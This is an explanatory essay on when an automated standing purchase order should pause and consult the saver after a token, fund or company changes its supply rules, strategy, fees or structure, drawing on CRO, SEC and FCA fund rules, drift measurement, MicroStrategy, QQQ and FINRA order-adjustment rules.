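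However, this argument proves too much if it covers every amendment, because Tom would still have "what he bought" even if a vote raised the supply to a trillion. The tax rules for bonds avoid that result with exceptions, such as one for a change of borrower. Besides, someone who joins a club whose members can vote to raise the fees has to accept the result, but can still decline to renew. Likewise, Tom accepted the amendment procedure, so he can't complain that the reissue broke CRO's rules, but he didn't promise to keep buying CRO under whatever rules the voters chose.

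### What Tom could reasonably have relied on

How far either argument applies to Tom depends partly on what Crypto.com had promised. Most of that promise was implied by the word "burn". Unchained knew of no publicly reported case of burned tokens being brought back. Jerry's Pool, a validator that voted no, complained that the team had used "burn" to represent a permanent reduction in supply and now wanted to undo it. Crypto.com had also committed to burning 10.4 billion tokens that were still locked, so the announcement was about future supply as well as past. But the announcement's stated purpose was decentralisation, and a burn removes existing tokens without preventing anyone from creating new ones. An undated guide by the staking company Figment describes CRO's maximum supply as "not explicitly capped".

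The amendment procedure was already public in 2022. Holders could see proposals and running vote totals, and Jerry's Pool reminded its delegators that they could override its vote. A buyer would have found it much harder to learn that Crypto.com could probably decide any vote, since even in 2025 reporters relied on unnamed sources to identify the validators it ran. Tom may have accepted that a community of holders could amend the token's rules without accepting that the issuer could. That weakens the claim that the reissue was part of what he bought.

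There is good evidence that scarcity was one reason some people bought CRO. One holder quoted by CoinDesk (2025) called the burn "a signal of commitment to scarcity and growth", and another told Unchained that it had been a "fantastic catalyst" for speculation. The early votes against the reissue also suggest that scarcity mattered, although some voters had other objections. The first objection Jerry's Pool listed was that nobody had explained how the reserve would use the money. Other customers bought CRO mainly for card rewards and may hardly have noticed the supply. The change that mattered to them came in 2026, when Crypto.com cut those rewards, in some cases while customers' tokens were still locked up.

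Tom bought because of the burn, so the reissue was a material change for him, and his executor should have paused the order and asked him. The executor had time to do this because the order ran on the first of each month, and Cronos published the proposal on 3 March and completed the upgrade on 18 March, with no purchase in between.

The answer could be different for someone who had placed the same order in January 2021, because the total supply then was 100 billion, the same as after the reissue.

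### Does a favourable change need fresh consent?

In May 2026 Cronos changed its supply rules again, this time in the holders' favour. As set out in Polkachu's *Prop 33*, the chain would keep a maximum of 100 billion CRO and reduce the rate at which it issues new tokens. The annual rate starts at 1% and shrinks by 6.8% a month, so after n months it is

1% × 0.932ⁿ.

That gives 0.43% after a year and 0.18% after two. CoinMarketCap's *Latest Cronos (CRO) News Update*, an automated summary, reports that the proposal passed on 20 May.

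The benefit is small compared with the reissue. Over all future months, the declining rate produces a total of roughly 1.2 billion new CRO, or about 1.2% of the supply, while the reserve releases about that many every month.

An executor wouldn't need Tom's consent to keep buying after this change. The change isn't material to Tom, since a cut in issuance gives someone who wants a scarce token no reason to stop buying. He might want to buy more, but the executor can't assume that, and continuing with $100 a month won't harm him while he decides.

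But it's not always obvious whom a change favours. Brooks (2026), in *NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance*, reported a vote to lower the maximum annual issuance of another token, NEAR, from 2.5% to 1.6%. The change, which still needed ratification, would reduce both dilution and the income from staking. Suppose half of all tokens are staked (an illustrative figure) and stakers receive everything the network issues. If annual issuance is i, a staker's holding grows by 2i a year while the total grows by i. The table shows how each holder's share of the total changes.

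| Holder | Change in share in a year at 2.5% issuance | At 1.6% issuance |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes and keeps the rewards | +2.4% | +1.6% |
| Doesn't stake | −2.4% | −1.6% |

Lower issuance helps people who don't stake at the expense of those who do. A principal who chose NEAR for its staking income might reasonably stop buying, even if the press reported the cut as good news. The Cronos proposal also affects holders differently, because it offers extra rewards of 2 to 7 percentage points a year to those who lock up their tokens for one to four years. An executor therefore can't call a change favourable without knowing why the principal bought the token.

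Even a plainly favourable change is worth reporting to the principal, because it could later be reversed. Cronos's new issuance settings, for example, can still be amended by vote. The buyer from January 2021 faced the same risk after the burn. If the executor had reported the burn and the buyer had confirmed the order because of it, the baseline would have moved to 30 billion. The 2025 reissue would then have been as good a reason to pause that order as it was to pause Tom's.

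## When a fund changes its strategy, is it still the fund that was chosen?

Cronos added 70 billion CRO after a vote that the token's issuer could probably decide alone. Managers of public funds have less freedom. They need investors to approve some changes of strategy and must give notice of others, though they can make many more without advance notice. In all these cases, a monthly order usually keeps buying because the fund still has the same units and often the same ticker.

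### Changes that need a vote in the United States

Section 13 of the U.S. Congress's *Investment Company Act of 1940* lists what a registered fund can't do without its shareholders' approval. A fund needs a vote before it:

- converts from an open-end fund, which redeems its units on request, to a closed-end fund, or the reverse;
- goes from diversified to non-diversified;
- borrows, lends, or trades in property or commodities in ways its registration statement doesn't provide for;
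- departs from its stated policy on concentrating in an industry, or from any other policy that only a vote can change;
- stops being an investment company.

A fund files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A policy is "fundamental" if only a vote of the fund's investors can change it. Congress lists some matters that require a vote, and each fund chooses which of its other policies to make fundamental, so two funds with identical holdings may need their investors' approval for different changes.

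Maya's fund would probably have needed a shareholder vote before replacing its water utilities with toll roads. A fund that holds only water utilities is concentrated in one industry, and if its registration statement makes that concentration a policy, switching to toll roads would depart from it. The SEC's registration form for closed-end funds, excerpted in the Federal Register (2023), sets the threshold for concentration at 25% of total assets, and the threshold for open-end funds is much the same. But the managers could avoid a vote if the statement named a broader industry, such as infrastructure. They could also avoid one by cutting water utilities from 100% to 40% of the fund and spreading the rest thinly over other industries, since 40% is still above the threshold.

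The majority a fund needs to approve a change is either more than half of all its shares, or 67% of the shares at a meeting where more than half are represented, whichever is less. If barely more than half are represented, holders of about 34% of all shares can approve a change for everyone.

Maya may not be one of them. If she voted against the toll roads, her executor has about as clear a reason to stop buying as it will ever get. If she voted for them, it has a good reason to continue. If she didn't vote, the result shows only what other people wanted.

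### The 80% rule for fund names

The SEC's Names Rule covers some changes that section 13 leaves to the managers. Since 2001, a fund whose name suggests a focus on a type of investment, an industry or a region has needed a policy of investing at least 80% of its assets in line with that focus. In 2023 the SEC extended this to names that suggest other characteristics, such as "growth", "value" or environmental and social aims. A fund can either make its 80% policy fundamental or commit to giving shareholders 60 days' notice before changing it.

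Under the Federal Register text, the fund must send this notice separately from other documents, though a paper notice can share an envelope with them. The notice must carry a prominent heading such as "Important Notice Regarding Change in Investment Policy", which also goes on the envelope or in the email's subject line. It describes the change and gives the effective date and any new name.

Suppose Maya's fund has "water utilities" in its name but a concentration policy broad enough to cover toll roads, so it only has to give notice of the change. The managers send the notice on 15 April, and the change takes effect on 14 June. Maya's order runs on 1 May and 1 June. Once the fund has given notice, the rule lets it go below 80% while it repositions its portfolio, so some of Maya's money could already be going into toll roads on both dates. An executor that waited for the effective date to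 respond would already have made both purchases.

Holdings can also fall below 80% without a change of policy. The test applies when the fund invests, so the fund doesn't breach the rule if toll roads it already owns rise in price. Under the 2023 amendments, the fund must check its portfolio at least quarterly. If it finds that it has fallen below 80%, its new investments must bring it back into compliance as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 90 days at most. At worst, the fund could take three months to notice and three more to recover, and Maya's order would run about six times during that time. The rule doesn't require the fund to notify her about the lapse.

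Faegre Drinker's *The SEC Proposes Amendments to N-PORT Filings Including Removing Names Rule Reporting* (2026) reports that, according to SEC staff guidance, a fund can also make immaterial changes to a non-fundamental 80% policy, or make the policy stricter, without the 60 days' notice. The same distinction applied to Cronos's two supply changes. A saver who wanted at least 80% in water has no reason to object to a minimum of 90%.

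A fund can avoid the 80% requirement with a name that suggests no particular focus. In 2023 the SEC estimated that 82% of funds had a minimum percentage for their stated focus, and that about 67% of those set it at 80% or higher. That comes to about 55% of all funds. In the SEC's view, even a fund that meets its minimum can have a misleading name if a substantial part of its risk or return comes from somewhere an investor wouldn't expect.

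### Why investors in some unlisted funds get a vote

The 2023 amendments treat closed-end funds and business development companies (funds that mostly finance smaller businesses) differently if their shares aren't listed on an exchange. These unlisted funds generally need a shareholder vote to change an 80% policy. The SEC's *Final Rules*, a fact sheet on the amendments, explains that their investors have limited ways to get out before the change.

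A fund can skip this vote if it gives investors 60 days' notice and then offers to buy back shares before the policy changes. The exception doesn't apply if investors ask to sell more shares than the fund offered to buy. If the buyback is a formal tender offer, the fund must also pay full net asset value for the shares.

So the SEC accepts notice where people can leave easily and otherwise requires either a vote or an exit. By that reasoning, Maya hardly needs a vote on her future purchases, because she can cancel the order in a minute. But if she ignores the notice, she buys more of the changed fund every month, while someone who ignores a notice about an existing investment just keeps what she has.

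Her executor could reasonably treat her silence as consent anyway. She has put $12,000 into the fund over five years, and if 60 days' notice is legally enough protection for that money, it seems fussy to demand more for the next $200. But she may have kept the $12,000 there only for tax reasons, or she may have missed the email. Her executor can guard against both by holding back one purchase and asking her.

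### When do the 2023 amendments apply?

According to a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the original deadlines were 11 December 2025 for fund groups with at least $1 billion in net assets and 11 June 2026 for smaller ones. In March 2025 the SEC moved both back by six months, to 11 June and 11 December 2026.

Some funds can comply later than these dates. According to the SEC's *Investment Company Names; Extension of Compliance Date* (2025), an existing open-end fund must comply by the effective date of the first annual prospectus update it files on or after the relevant date. A fund in a large group whose financial year ends in December would normally file that update early in 2027, so it has until about May. A fund in a small group that files its 2026 update shortly before 11 December could have until late 2027.

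In February 2026 the SEC changed the timetable again, but only for the related reporting on Form N-PORT, a regular return of a fund's holdings. SEC's *Investment Company Names* (2026) moved that reporting to 17 November 2027 for groups with at least $10 billion and to 18 May 2028 for the rest. The rule itself kept its June and December 2026 dates. The SEC also proposed to drop the N-PORT reporting entirely, and JD Supra's *SEC Initiates Review of ESG Fund Names Rule* (2026) reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins intends to review the 2023 amendments with the aim of reducing reporting burdens.

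The delayed reports would have shown an executor what percentage of each fund's assets matched the fund's name, and which holdings counted toward that percentage. Without them, an executor has to classify the holdings itself. It will at least have the fund's definition of the words in its name, which the amendments require in the prospectus in machine-readable form.

### Three grades of change in the United Kingdom

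The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *COLL 4.3 Approvals and notifications* divides changes to authorised funds into three grades. The manager needs investors' approval for a fundamental change, must give them written notice of a significant one, and must inform them of a notifiable one in an appropriate way and at an appropriate time.

| Grade | Test | What the manager must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Changes the fund's purposes or nature, may materially prejudice an investor, alters its risk profile, or introduces a new type of payment out of the fund | Win an extraordinary resolution, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast |
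| Significant | Isn't fundamental, but affects investors' ability to exercise their rights, would reasonably be expected to make them reconsider, or raises certain payments | Give at least 60 days' written notice |
| Notifiable | Is neither of these, but investors must know about it unless the manager considers it insignificant | Tell them in a suitable way, which may be after the event |

The second test for a significant change is whether it "would reasonably be expected to cause the unitholder to reconsider his participation". That is very close to the test for a material change to a standing order. The main difference is that a fund manager applying the FCA's test has to imagine an ordinary investor, while Maya's executor can consider what Maya herself wanted. Under the FCA's guidance, for example, a change from monthly to annual income is likely to be fundamental, but it wouldn't matter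 to someone who reinvests every payment.

The lowest grade, the notifiable change, can include changes that matter a great deal to some investors. The FCA says one example might be the departure of a named manager on whose reputation the fund was sold. A saver who picked the fund because of that manager could learn of the departure from a website or the next annual report, several purchases later. A change in the fund's name may also fall into this grade.

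The same change can be classified differently under US and UK rules. In the US, much depends on what the fund wrote in its own documents. In the UK, the manager has to consider the effect of the proposed change, but still decides its grade. The table below applies both sets of rules to invented cases. It assumes the US fund is open-end, has the relevant word in its name, and hasn't made its 80% policy fundamental. The answers are inferences from the rules, not rulings.

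| Change | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Water utilities fall from 95% to 85% of a water fund | Neither vote nor notice | Probably neither, or information afterwards |
| The fund cuts its minimum for water from 80% to 60% and changes its name | 60 days' notice | At least 60 days' notice if investors would reconsider; a vote if it changes the fund's nature |
| The fund leaves water for toll roads | Vote, if it has a stated policy of concentrating in water | Vote |
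| A Japanese share fund becomes an Indian one | 60 days' notice | Vote |

The last row shows the largest difference. A country isn't an industry, so section 13's rule on concentration doesn't apply, and the US fund only has to give notice. The FCA's guidance lists a move from seeking growth in one country to seeking it in another as a likely fundamental change. An American and a British saver with the same order could therefore see the same change, but only the British saver would get a vote, and neither country's rules would stop the order.

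### When one fund has to keep buying another

The FCA has a rule for feeder funds, which work quite like a standing order. A feeder fund puts most or all of its investors' money into one other fund, called the master, and keeps doing so as new money comes in. When the master changes, the feeder's manager has to grade the effect on the feeder's own investors.

If the master changes its objective in a way that alters its risk profile, that is a fundamental change for the feeder. The FCA says the feeder's manager should then get the feeder's investors to approve continuing with the master, or propose a different one. The manager can't rely on approval from the master's investors. If the manager learns of the change too late to hold a vote or give 60 days' notice, it must use reasonable endeavours to tell the feeder's investors as soon as possible, so they can judge whether to continue.

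Maya's executor is in much the same position as the feeder's manager, because it spends someone else's money on a fund whose own investors may have approved a change. The feeder rule supports asking the people who supply the money, and it makes any replacement a proposal for them to consider. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that Maya's executor can't move her to AQUA on its own. But a feeder's manager has wider duties than a broker's order system, so the rule is a useful model but not evidence of what a broker is already required to do.

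### Do investors choose the name or the holdings?

If most investors chose funds by name alone, a fund that kept its name would still match their description of it, whatever it held. *Changing Names with Style* (Cooper, Gulen and Rau, 2005) studied US mutual funds that took names reflecting a style of investing that was then popular. The funds' performance did not improve, but over the following year they had an estimated average cumulative abnormal inflow of 28%, so a fund with $100 million would have received about $28 million more than expected without the name change.

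The inflow was similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name. The researchers concluded that cosmetic changes had influenced investors irrationally. That seems right for many of them, but they may still have cared about the holdings. Someone who buys a "value" fund that owns few value shares has probably used the name as an easy guide to the holdings, and would be annoyed to learn that it was wrong. The study is therefore better evidence that investors don't check holdings than that they don't care about them. It also covers funds that changed names before they had to comply with the 2001 Names Rule, and it measures decisions to invest, not orders already running.

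A benchmark, the index a fund compares its returns with, can mislead in the same way. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named a benchmark that didn't match their actual style. Performance against that benchmark still affected how much new money came in, even after Sensoy controlled for better measures of performance.

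Funds can also change their benchmark. In *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi found that US funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high ones. Since the new index also applies to earlier years, the changes made the funds' records look better. The funds went on to perform poorly but attracted additional money. An executor that judged a fund only by whether it still beat its stated benchmark could miss both the poor returns and the change of benchmark. It would do better to record the original benchmark as part of the baseline.

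### How to measure gradual drift

Strategy drift is movement of a fund's holdings or policy away from the baseline, by one decision or by degrees. An executor can measure the movement in holdings with the formula

D(t) = ½ × Σᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

Here wᵢ(t) is the percentage of the fund in category i today, and wᵢ(0) is the percentage on the baseline date. The formula adds up the size of each category's change, whether up or down, and halves the total because every percentage point that leaves one category enters another and would otherwise count twice. For a fund that doesn't borrow or bet against shares, D runs from 0, if nothing has moved, to 100, if everything has. Cremers and Petajisto (2009), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, used the same formula to compare a fund with its index.

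Suppose Maya's fund starts with 94% in water utilities and 6% in electricity companies, and its managers then move slowly towards toll roads. Her executor has instructions to ask her about any change of more than 10 points.

| Date | Water utilities | Electricity companies | Toll roads | Change since last year | Change since baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94% | 6% | 0% | – | – |
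| Year 1 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Year 2 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 9 points | 17 points |
| Year 3 | 69% | 15% | 16% | 9 points | 25 points |
| Year 4 | 60% | 16% | 24% | 9 points | 34 points |

By year 4, water has fallen by 34 points, electricity has risen by 10 and toll roads have risen by 24, so D = ½ × (34 + 10 + 24) = 34. An executor that compares each year with the last never sees a change of more than 9 points and never asks. An executor that compares each year with the baseline asks Maya in year 2. (The yearly changes add up to 35, not 34, because electricity dipped by a point in year 3 and then recovered.)

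The managers can get a change of any size past the yearly comparison if they spread it over enough years. At 9 points a year, they could replace the whole portfolio in 12 years. The US tax test for changes in a bond's yield has the same gap.

The baseline should move only when Maya confirms the order, not every year. She received a report each year and kept her order going, but that is weak evidence that she chose each new portfolio unless she read the reports. If she looked at the year 2 portfolio and said she was happy with it, the executor would compare later years with 77%, 16% and 7%. The change would be 9 points in year 3 and 17 in year 4, when the executor would ask her again.

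Like a fixed baseline, the Names Rule's 80% minimum has the advantage of not moving when the portfolio does. In the example, water falls below 80% in year 2, so a fund with "water" in its name would have to restore its holdings or give notice of a new policy. But a fall from 94% to 80%, a change of 14 points, wouldn't breach the minimum.

### What the drift figure leaves out

D depends heavily on the categories used. If the managers replaced every water company in the fund with a different one, D would be 100 by company and 0 by industry. Maya wanted water utilities and had no preference among them, so her executor should compare by industry. Someone who picked the fund because it excluded a certain company would need a different check, since even a 1% holding in it could be too much.

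Price changes can also cause drift without any trading. If a fund is split evenly between water companies and toll roads, and the water companies double in price while the toll roads stay level, water becomes two-thirds of the portfolio and D is almost 17. The managers have done nothing wrong, but if the principal wanted an even split, the next purchase no longer provides one.

D also ignores direction. Maya would presumably welcome a move from 90% to 100% in water, even though it counts as 10 points. And the formula misses changes that barely affect the weights, such as a decision to use derivatives in a way that makes returns more volatile, which the FCA's guidance treats as likely to be fundamental. A high figure is therefore a reason for the executor to look at the fund and ask Maya, but it doesn't show that she would want to stop, and important changes can still have happened when the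 figure is low.

Index funds need a different baseline because their holdings are meant to change with the index. The index itself and the rules for choosing its members should stay constant. In 2013, for example, Vanguard moved its emerging markets fund from an MSCI index to an FTSE index that doesn't include South Korea, which had been about 15% of the fund. It sold the Korean shares over about six months, in weekly steps of well under one percentage point each, and the exchange-traded units kept the ticker VWO. An executor that had recorded the name of the index would have noticed the change before the first sale.

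### When a company changes its business

In 2020 MicroStrategy sold data-analysis software and traded under the ticker MSTR. That August it put $250 million of its cash into bitcoin. It kept buying, later with money it raised from investors, until its bitcoin was worth far more than its software business. It renamed itself Strategy in 2025 but kept the ticker. A standing order for MSTR placed in 2019 would at first have bought shares in a software company, and later mostly an interest in bitcoin.

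MicroStrategy's directors didn't need a shareholder vote to do this. American company charters usually allow any lawful business, and section 13 applies only to investment companies. Shareholders vote on some large decisions, such as most mergers, but the board decides what to do with spare cash. In August 2020 the company also offered to buy back up to $250 million of its own shares. This gave some shareholders a way out, much like the buyback that lets an unlisted fund skip a vote, although MSTR holders could sell on the exchange anyway.

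MicroStrategy's shareholders had arguably accepted the directors' discretion over the whole business. A fund with a stated mandate is different because it has told buyers what it will do with their money. The managers of Maya's fund can choose only which water utilities to own.

The change at MicroStrategy still matters, because a person who chose it in 2019 as a steady software business could very reasonably decide not to buy bitcoin through it. For an executor, funds and companies differ mainly in the evidence available. The executor can check a fund's holdings against its prospectus, and can assume at first that the buyer wanted what the prospectus described. A company's filings describe its present business but don't commit the company to keeping it, so the executor can't tell from them whether the buyer wanted software, the company or its chief executive. Only the principal can explain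 that, preferably when placing the order. If the order records no reason, the executor should still ask once the original business has become a small part of what each share represents, because by then the executor has no good way to guess the answer.

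## Do altered fees undo the choice?

Maya's fund could become a worse purchase by raising its fees, even if it kept all its water utilities. Its ticker and name would stay the same, and her order would run as usual.

### Who has to approve a higher charge?

A saver may pay several charges at once. The management fee goes to the company that runs the fund. A distribution fee, called a 12b-1 fee in the US after the SEC rule that allows it, pays for marketing and for the brokers who sell the fund. Both come out of the fund's assets as a yearly percentage. A manager may also temporarily waive part of its fee to attract buyers, so the cost rises when the waiver ends. The platform may also charge for each purchase.

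In US funds, the management fee has the strongest protection. Section 15 of the Investment Company Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a written contract with the manager that "precisely describes all compensation". The fund's investors must approve the contract by the same majority needed to change a fundamental policy, so a higher fee needs a new vote. A majority of the independent directors must also approve it. The SEC explains that a fund's investors ordinarily prefer lower fees, while the management company's shareholders often want higher ones. The contract also ends automatically if the manager assigns it to someone else, so investors sometimes vote on a fee that isn't changing.

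The rule as printed by the SEC (1997) requires investors' approval before a fund can "increase materially the amount to be spent for distribution". An SEC statement from January 2025, posted on OMB.report, describes the same requirement. Investors can also end the distribution plan at any time, as the SEC noted in the Federal Register (1996). These votes seem rare. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Seeks Comments to Keep Rule 12b-1 Paperwork Rolling*, the SEC estimates that about 250 fund families have at least one fund with a distribution plan, but that only about three funds a year prepare the documents for a vote. The estimate of three excludes fee increases too small to count as material.

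The end of a fee waiver doesn't appear to need a vote, because it only restores a fee already in the contract. In July 2026 BlackRock (2026) announced a fund called IQQ with a fee of 0.12%, reduced to 0.10% until 31 July 2027. BlackRock's *Meet IQQ* describes the reduction as contractual, so BlackRock has to honour it until that date. Someone with a monthly order can expect to pay 0.12% afterwards unless BlackRock extends the reduction.

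An expiring waiver can also more than double a fee. For a year from 23 July 2024, BlackRock charged 0.12% on the first $2.5 billion in its ether trust and 0.25% on anything above that. All investors paid the weighted average of the two rates, so a saver's fee could go up because other people had bought. If the trust had held $5 billion, the average would have been 0.185%. After the waiver expired, BlackRock charged 0.25% on everything. The trust isn't registered under the Investment Company Act, so section 15 doesn't apply to it.

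| Charge | What an increase requires in a registered US fund | Would stopping the order avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Management fee | A vote of investors and approval by independent directors | Only on units not yet bought |
| Distribution fee | The same, if the increase is material | Only on units not yet bought |
| End of a waiver | Disclosure, but apparently no new vote | Only on units not yet bought |
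| Platform's charge per purchase | Whatever the customer's agreement with the platform says | Yes |

A fund's other costs, such as custody and audits, can also rise without a vote, unless the manager has agreed to pay them out of its own fee.

### What a higher fee costs a monthly saver

Let P be the monthly purchase, g the yearly return before fees, f the yearly fee and n the number of months. If we spread the yearly return evenly over the months, the monthly return after fees is r = (g − f)/12. The final sum is then

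V = P × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] / r.

Suppose Maya buys $200 a month for 30 years, or 360 months, and the fund earns 6% a year before fees. With an annual fee of 0.20%, the monthly return after fees, r, is 0.058/12, or about 0.483%.

| Yearly fee | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | $200,900 |
| 0.20% | $193,400 |
| 0.30% | $189,800 |
| 0.75% | $174,400 |

She pays in $72,000 in every case. With a fee of 0.75% instead of 0.20%, she ends up with about $19,000 less, which is almost a tenth of what she would have had with the lower fee.

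If the fee is 0.20% for the first 20 years and then rises to 0.75%, she loses about $9,500 by year 30. Roughly 90% of that loss comes from the units she already had when the fee rose. If her executor had stopped the order then and she had put her later savings into an equally good fund at 0.20%, she would have avoided only about $950 of the loss. The executor should therefore tell her about the increase promptly, because whether she keeps the old units matters much more than whether she buys new ones.

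Maya pays a platform's charge once on each purchase, whereas she pays the fund's fee every year. A charge of $1 takes 0.5% of each $200 purchase. At a fund fee of 0.20%, it would cost her about $970 over the 30 years, less than if the fund had raised its yearly fee by 0.03 percentage points. On a $20 order, the same $1 would take 5% of every purchase, and the saver would have good reason to buy less often.

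### Why small increases are hard to notice

The fund deducts its fee from its assets, so Maya never gets a bill, and her statement shows only what is left. If the fee were 0.75% from the start, the extra 0.55 percentage points would cost her about $6 in the first year, when she has little invested, and more than $900 in the last.

Market movements also hide the fee. MarketBeat's *Invesco QQQ (NASDAQ:QQQ) Stock Price Down 2.6%* reports one day's fall in a fund that charges 0.18% a year, so investors lost as much that day as the fee takes in about 14 years. They would all have seen the price fall, but it may recover, while the fee keeps adding up. finanzen.at's *Vanguard's Growth ETF Charges a Fraction of Invesco QQQ's Fee* (2026) compares yearly fees of 0.03% and 0.18% on $10,000, assuming growth of 10% a year before fees. The difference starts at $15 a year and grows to a total of about $1,800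 after 20 years.

An executor can read the current fee in the prospectus and should compare it with the baseline, as with strategy drift. Eleven yearly increases of 0.05 percentage points would raise Maya's fee from 0.20% to 0.75%, though no single increase would look important.

### Is the fee part of the fund?

If Maya's fund raises its fee to 0.75%, it still owns the same water utilities. Under the object reading, it is still the fund she chose, because the fee is one of the terms on which she holds it, just as rent is for a tenant's flat.

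A difference in fees can distinguish two instruments that exist side by side, but changing an instrument's fee doesn't turn it into a new one. Many US mutual funds divide a single portfolio into share classes with different fees, each with its own ticker and codes. These classes are different instruments because their units aren't interchangeable. But when a class raises its fee, its old and new units all bear the higher fee, so they stay interchangeable, as they did after the switch to toll roads.

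The description reading gives a different answer if low cost was the reason for the choice, as it often is with index funds. The Daily Upside's *BlackRock Takes On Invesco, State Street With New Nasdaq-100 ETF* lists four exchange-traded funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index:

- QQQ, from Invesco, at 0.18%;
- QQQM, also from Invesco, at 0.15%;
- IQQ, from BlackRock, at 0.12%, or 0.10% with the waiver;
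- QNDX, from State Street, at 0.10%.

A saver who picked QNDX from this list probably did so for the fee. If State Street raised the fee to 0.30%, QNDX would be the same fund, but it would no longer fit the description the saver chose it under. Maya's case is less clear. She wanted water utilities, and if no other fund offers them for less, she might well accept 0.75%. But an increase that large could reasonably change her decision, so her executor should ask.

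"Low cost" can also mean cheaper than the alternatives. Suppose a saver set up an order for QQQM in 2025 because it cost less than QQQ. In the summer of 2026, two funds arrived that cost less than QQQM, but QQQM's own fee hadn't gone up. QQQM still matches its baseline, so there is no material change. The executor could usefully mention the cheaper funds, but it has no reason to stop the order unless the saver asked for the cheapest fund available.

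### Invesco QQQ in December 2025

QQQ cut its fee from 0.20% to 0.18% at the same time as it changed its legal structure. Until December 2025 it was a unit investment trust, an old form of fund with no board of directors. Invesco asked investors to approve converting it into an open-end fund with a board of trustees. Bloomberg Law's *Invesco Delays Proxy Vote on the Future of $400 Billion QQQ Fund* (2025) reported on 24 October that Invesco had postponed the investors' meeting until 5 December. On 19 December Invesco (2025) announced that investors had approved the change and that it expected QQQ to begin trading in its new form on 22 December.

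Invesco told investors that the index and the management team were the same and that the conversion had no tax consequences for them. Someone who bought QQQ on the first of every month would have received units of a trust in December and shares in an open-end fund in January.

Invesco's income rose even though the fee fell. Invesco had never earned a management fee from QQQ before, according to *Invesco Eyes Profits From QQQ Structure Switch* (2025). *Invesco’s $400B QQQ ETF Faces Voting Delay* reports that about 0.14% of the new 0.18% would cover the index licence and other costs, leaving Invesco 0.04% as additional net revenue. That is about $160 million a year on the fund's $402 billion, though the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Invesco Unlocks $180 Million Windfall After QQQ Vote Passes* (2025) put the gain at $180 million.

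Investors gained some protection as well. Nasdaq (2025), which owns the index, said Invesco would pay the licence fee out of its own management fee if investors approved the change. A more expensive licence would then reduce Invesco's profit, and Invesco would need another vote under section 15 to raise the 0.18% fee.

Under the object reading, QQQ seems to be the same fund. Its investors kept their holdings, and the change resembles a state bank becoming a national bank, which Justice Linn cited as a change that doesn't defeat a gift of shares. Most savers' orders could also continue under the description reading, since those savers wanted the index and now pay slightly less for it. An exception might be a saver who liked the old trust because it couldn't lend out the shares it held. The new structure allows lending, which earns the fund money but carries a small risk that borrowers won't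 return the shares. The executor should treat the conversion as a reason to ask that saver, even though the fee went down.

The executor would also need an up-to-date source. Months after the conversion, MarketBeat still described QQQ as a unit investment trust, under the old name "PowerShares QQQ Trust". An executor that relied on that page would have found no change to report.

### Do investors respond to fees?

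QQQ and QQQM are useful to compare because the same company runs both and they track the same index. Investors put a net $1.6 billion into QQQM and took a net $8 billion out of QQQ in the first two months of 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *State Street Follows BlackRock With Filing to Challenge Invesco’s QQQ*. QQQM had also attracted more money over the previous 12 months, probably in part because it was cheaper.

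This is weak evidence about fees. Investors withdrew money from QQQ just after its fee had fallen, and at most a fifth of that money could have gone into QQQM. QQQ is also popular with short-term traders, who may have sold for reasons unrelated to the 0.03 percentage point difference in fees. Even after the withdrawals, QQQ was several times the size of QQQM, so most of the money was still in the more expensive fund.

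Two analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence suggested why in The Daily Upside. Athanasios Psarofagis thought a fee difference of a couple of hundredths of a percentage point probably wouldn't make people who already held one of Invesco's funds switch. James Seyffart said traders would stay with QQQ because it is so easy to trade, but long-term investors would seriously consider the cheaper funds.

A saver who buys $200 a month is a long-term investor and has little use for QQQ's trading volume. Over 30 years, on the same assumptions as in Maya's example, a fee of 0.15% instead of 0.18% would leave that saver about $1,100 better off. Switching is also easy. The saver can direct new purchases to QQQM and keep the old QQQ shares, which avoids a sale and therefore tax on any gain. Someone who doesn't switch may have decided that $1,100 over 30 years isn't worth the trouble, or may never have looked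 at the fee. The executor can't tell which just because the order is still running.

### Does a fee cut need a response?

A lower fee is no reason to stop buying, just as Cronos's cut in issuance is no reason for Tom to stop. On Maya's $200 a month, a fee cut from 0.20% to 0.18% would add about $740 over 30 years. But her executor should check what else changed with the fee, since QQQ's fee cut came with a new legal structure.

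As with the CRO burn, a fee cut lowers the baseline only if she confirms the order afterwards. If she doesn't, and her fund's fee goes from 0.20% to 0.10% and back, she is paying the fee she originally accepted.

When a fee waiver is temporary, the baseline should record the reduced fee, the full fee, and the date the full fee takes effect. A saver who ordered IQQ in July 2026 and saw both fees has already accepted 0.12% from August 2027, so the executor needn't pause when that fee begins. If BlackRock charged 0.20% instead, the executor should ask the saver.

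## What do brokers and retirement plans do with standing purchases when an instrument changes?

Brokers' rules offer little help to a saver who wants an order to stop when a fund raises its fee or changes its strategy. They mostly deal with splits, mergers and delistings, which change how many shares there are or whether anyone can trade them. In US retirement plans, an employer that drops a fund can move a member's savings into a similar one unless the member objects.

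### How US brokers adjust waiting orders

FINRA is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, supervised by the SEC. FINRA's *5330. Adjustment of Orders* covers "open orders", which stay in effect until the broker executes them, the customer cancels them or they expire. A typical one is a limit order to buy 100 shares if the price falls to $50.

*Notice To Members 94-9* (1994), from FINRA's predecessor NASD, describes how brokers handled open orders before there was a rule. Some adjusted the orders automatically, some withdrew them, some asked the customer, and others did nothing. Two orders placed with the same broker could be treated differently if the broker had routed them to different firms.

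Under the current rule, the broker's duty depends on the event:

- **Cash dividend of a cent or more:** lower the limit price by the dividend.
- **Split or stock dividend:** lower the limit price and increase the number of shares.
- **Dividend in cash or shares, at the shareholder's choice:** lower the limit price by whichever is worth more.
- **Distribution whose value can't be determined:** leave the order alone until the customer reconfirms it.
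- **Reverse split:** cancel the order.
- **Split, where the rule doesn't otherwise require an adjustment to a pending order:** promptly tell the customer.

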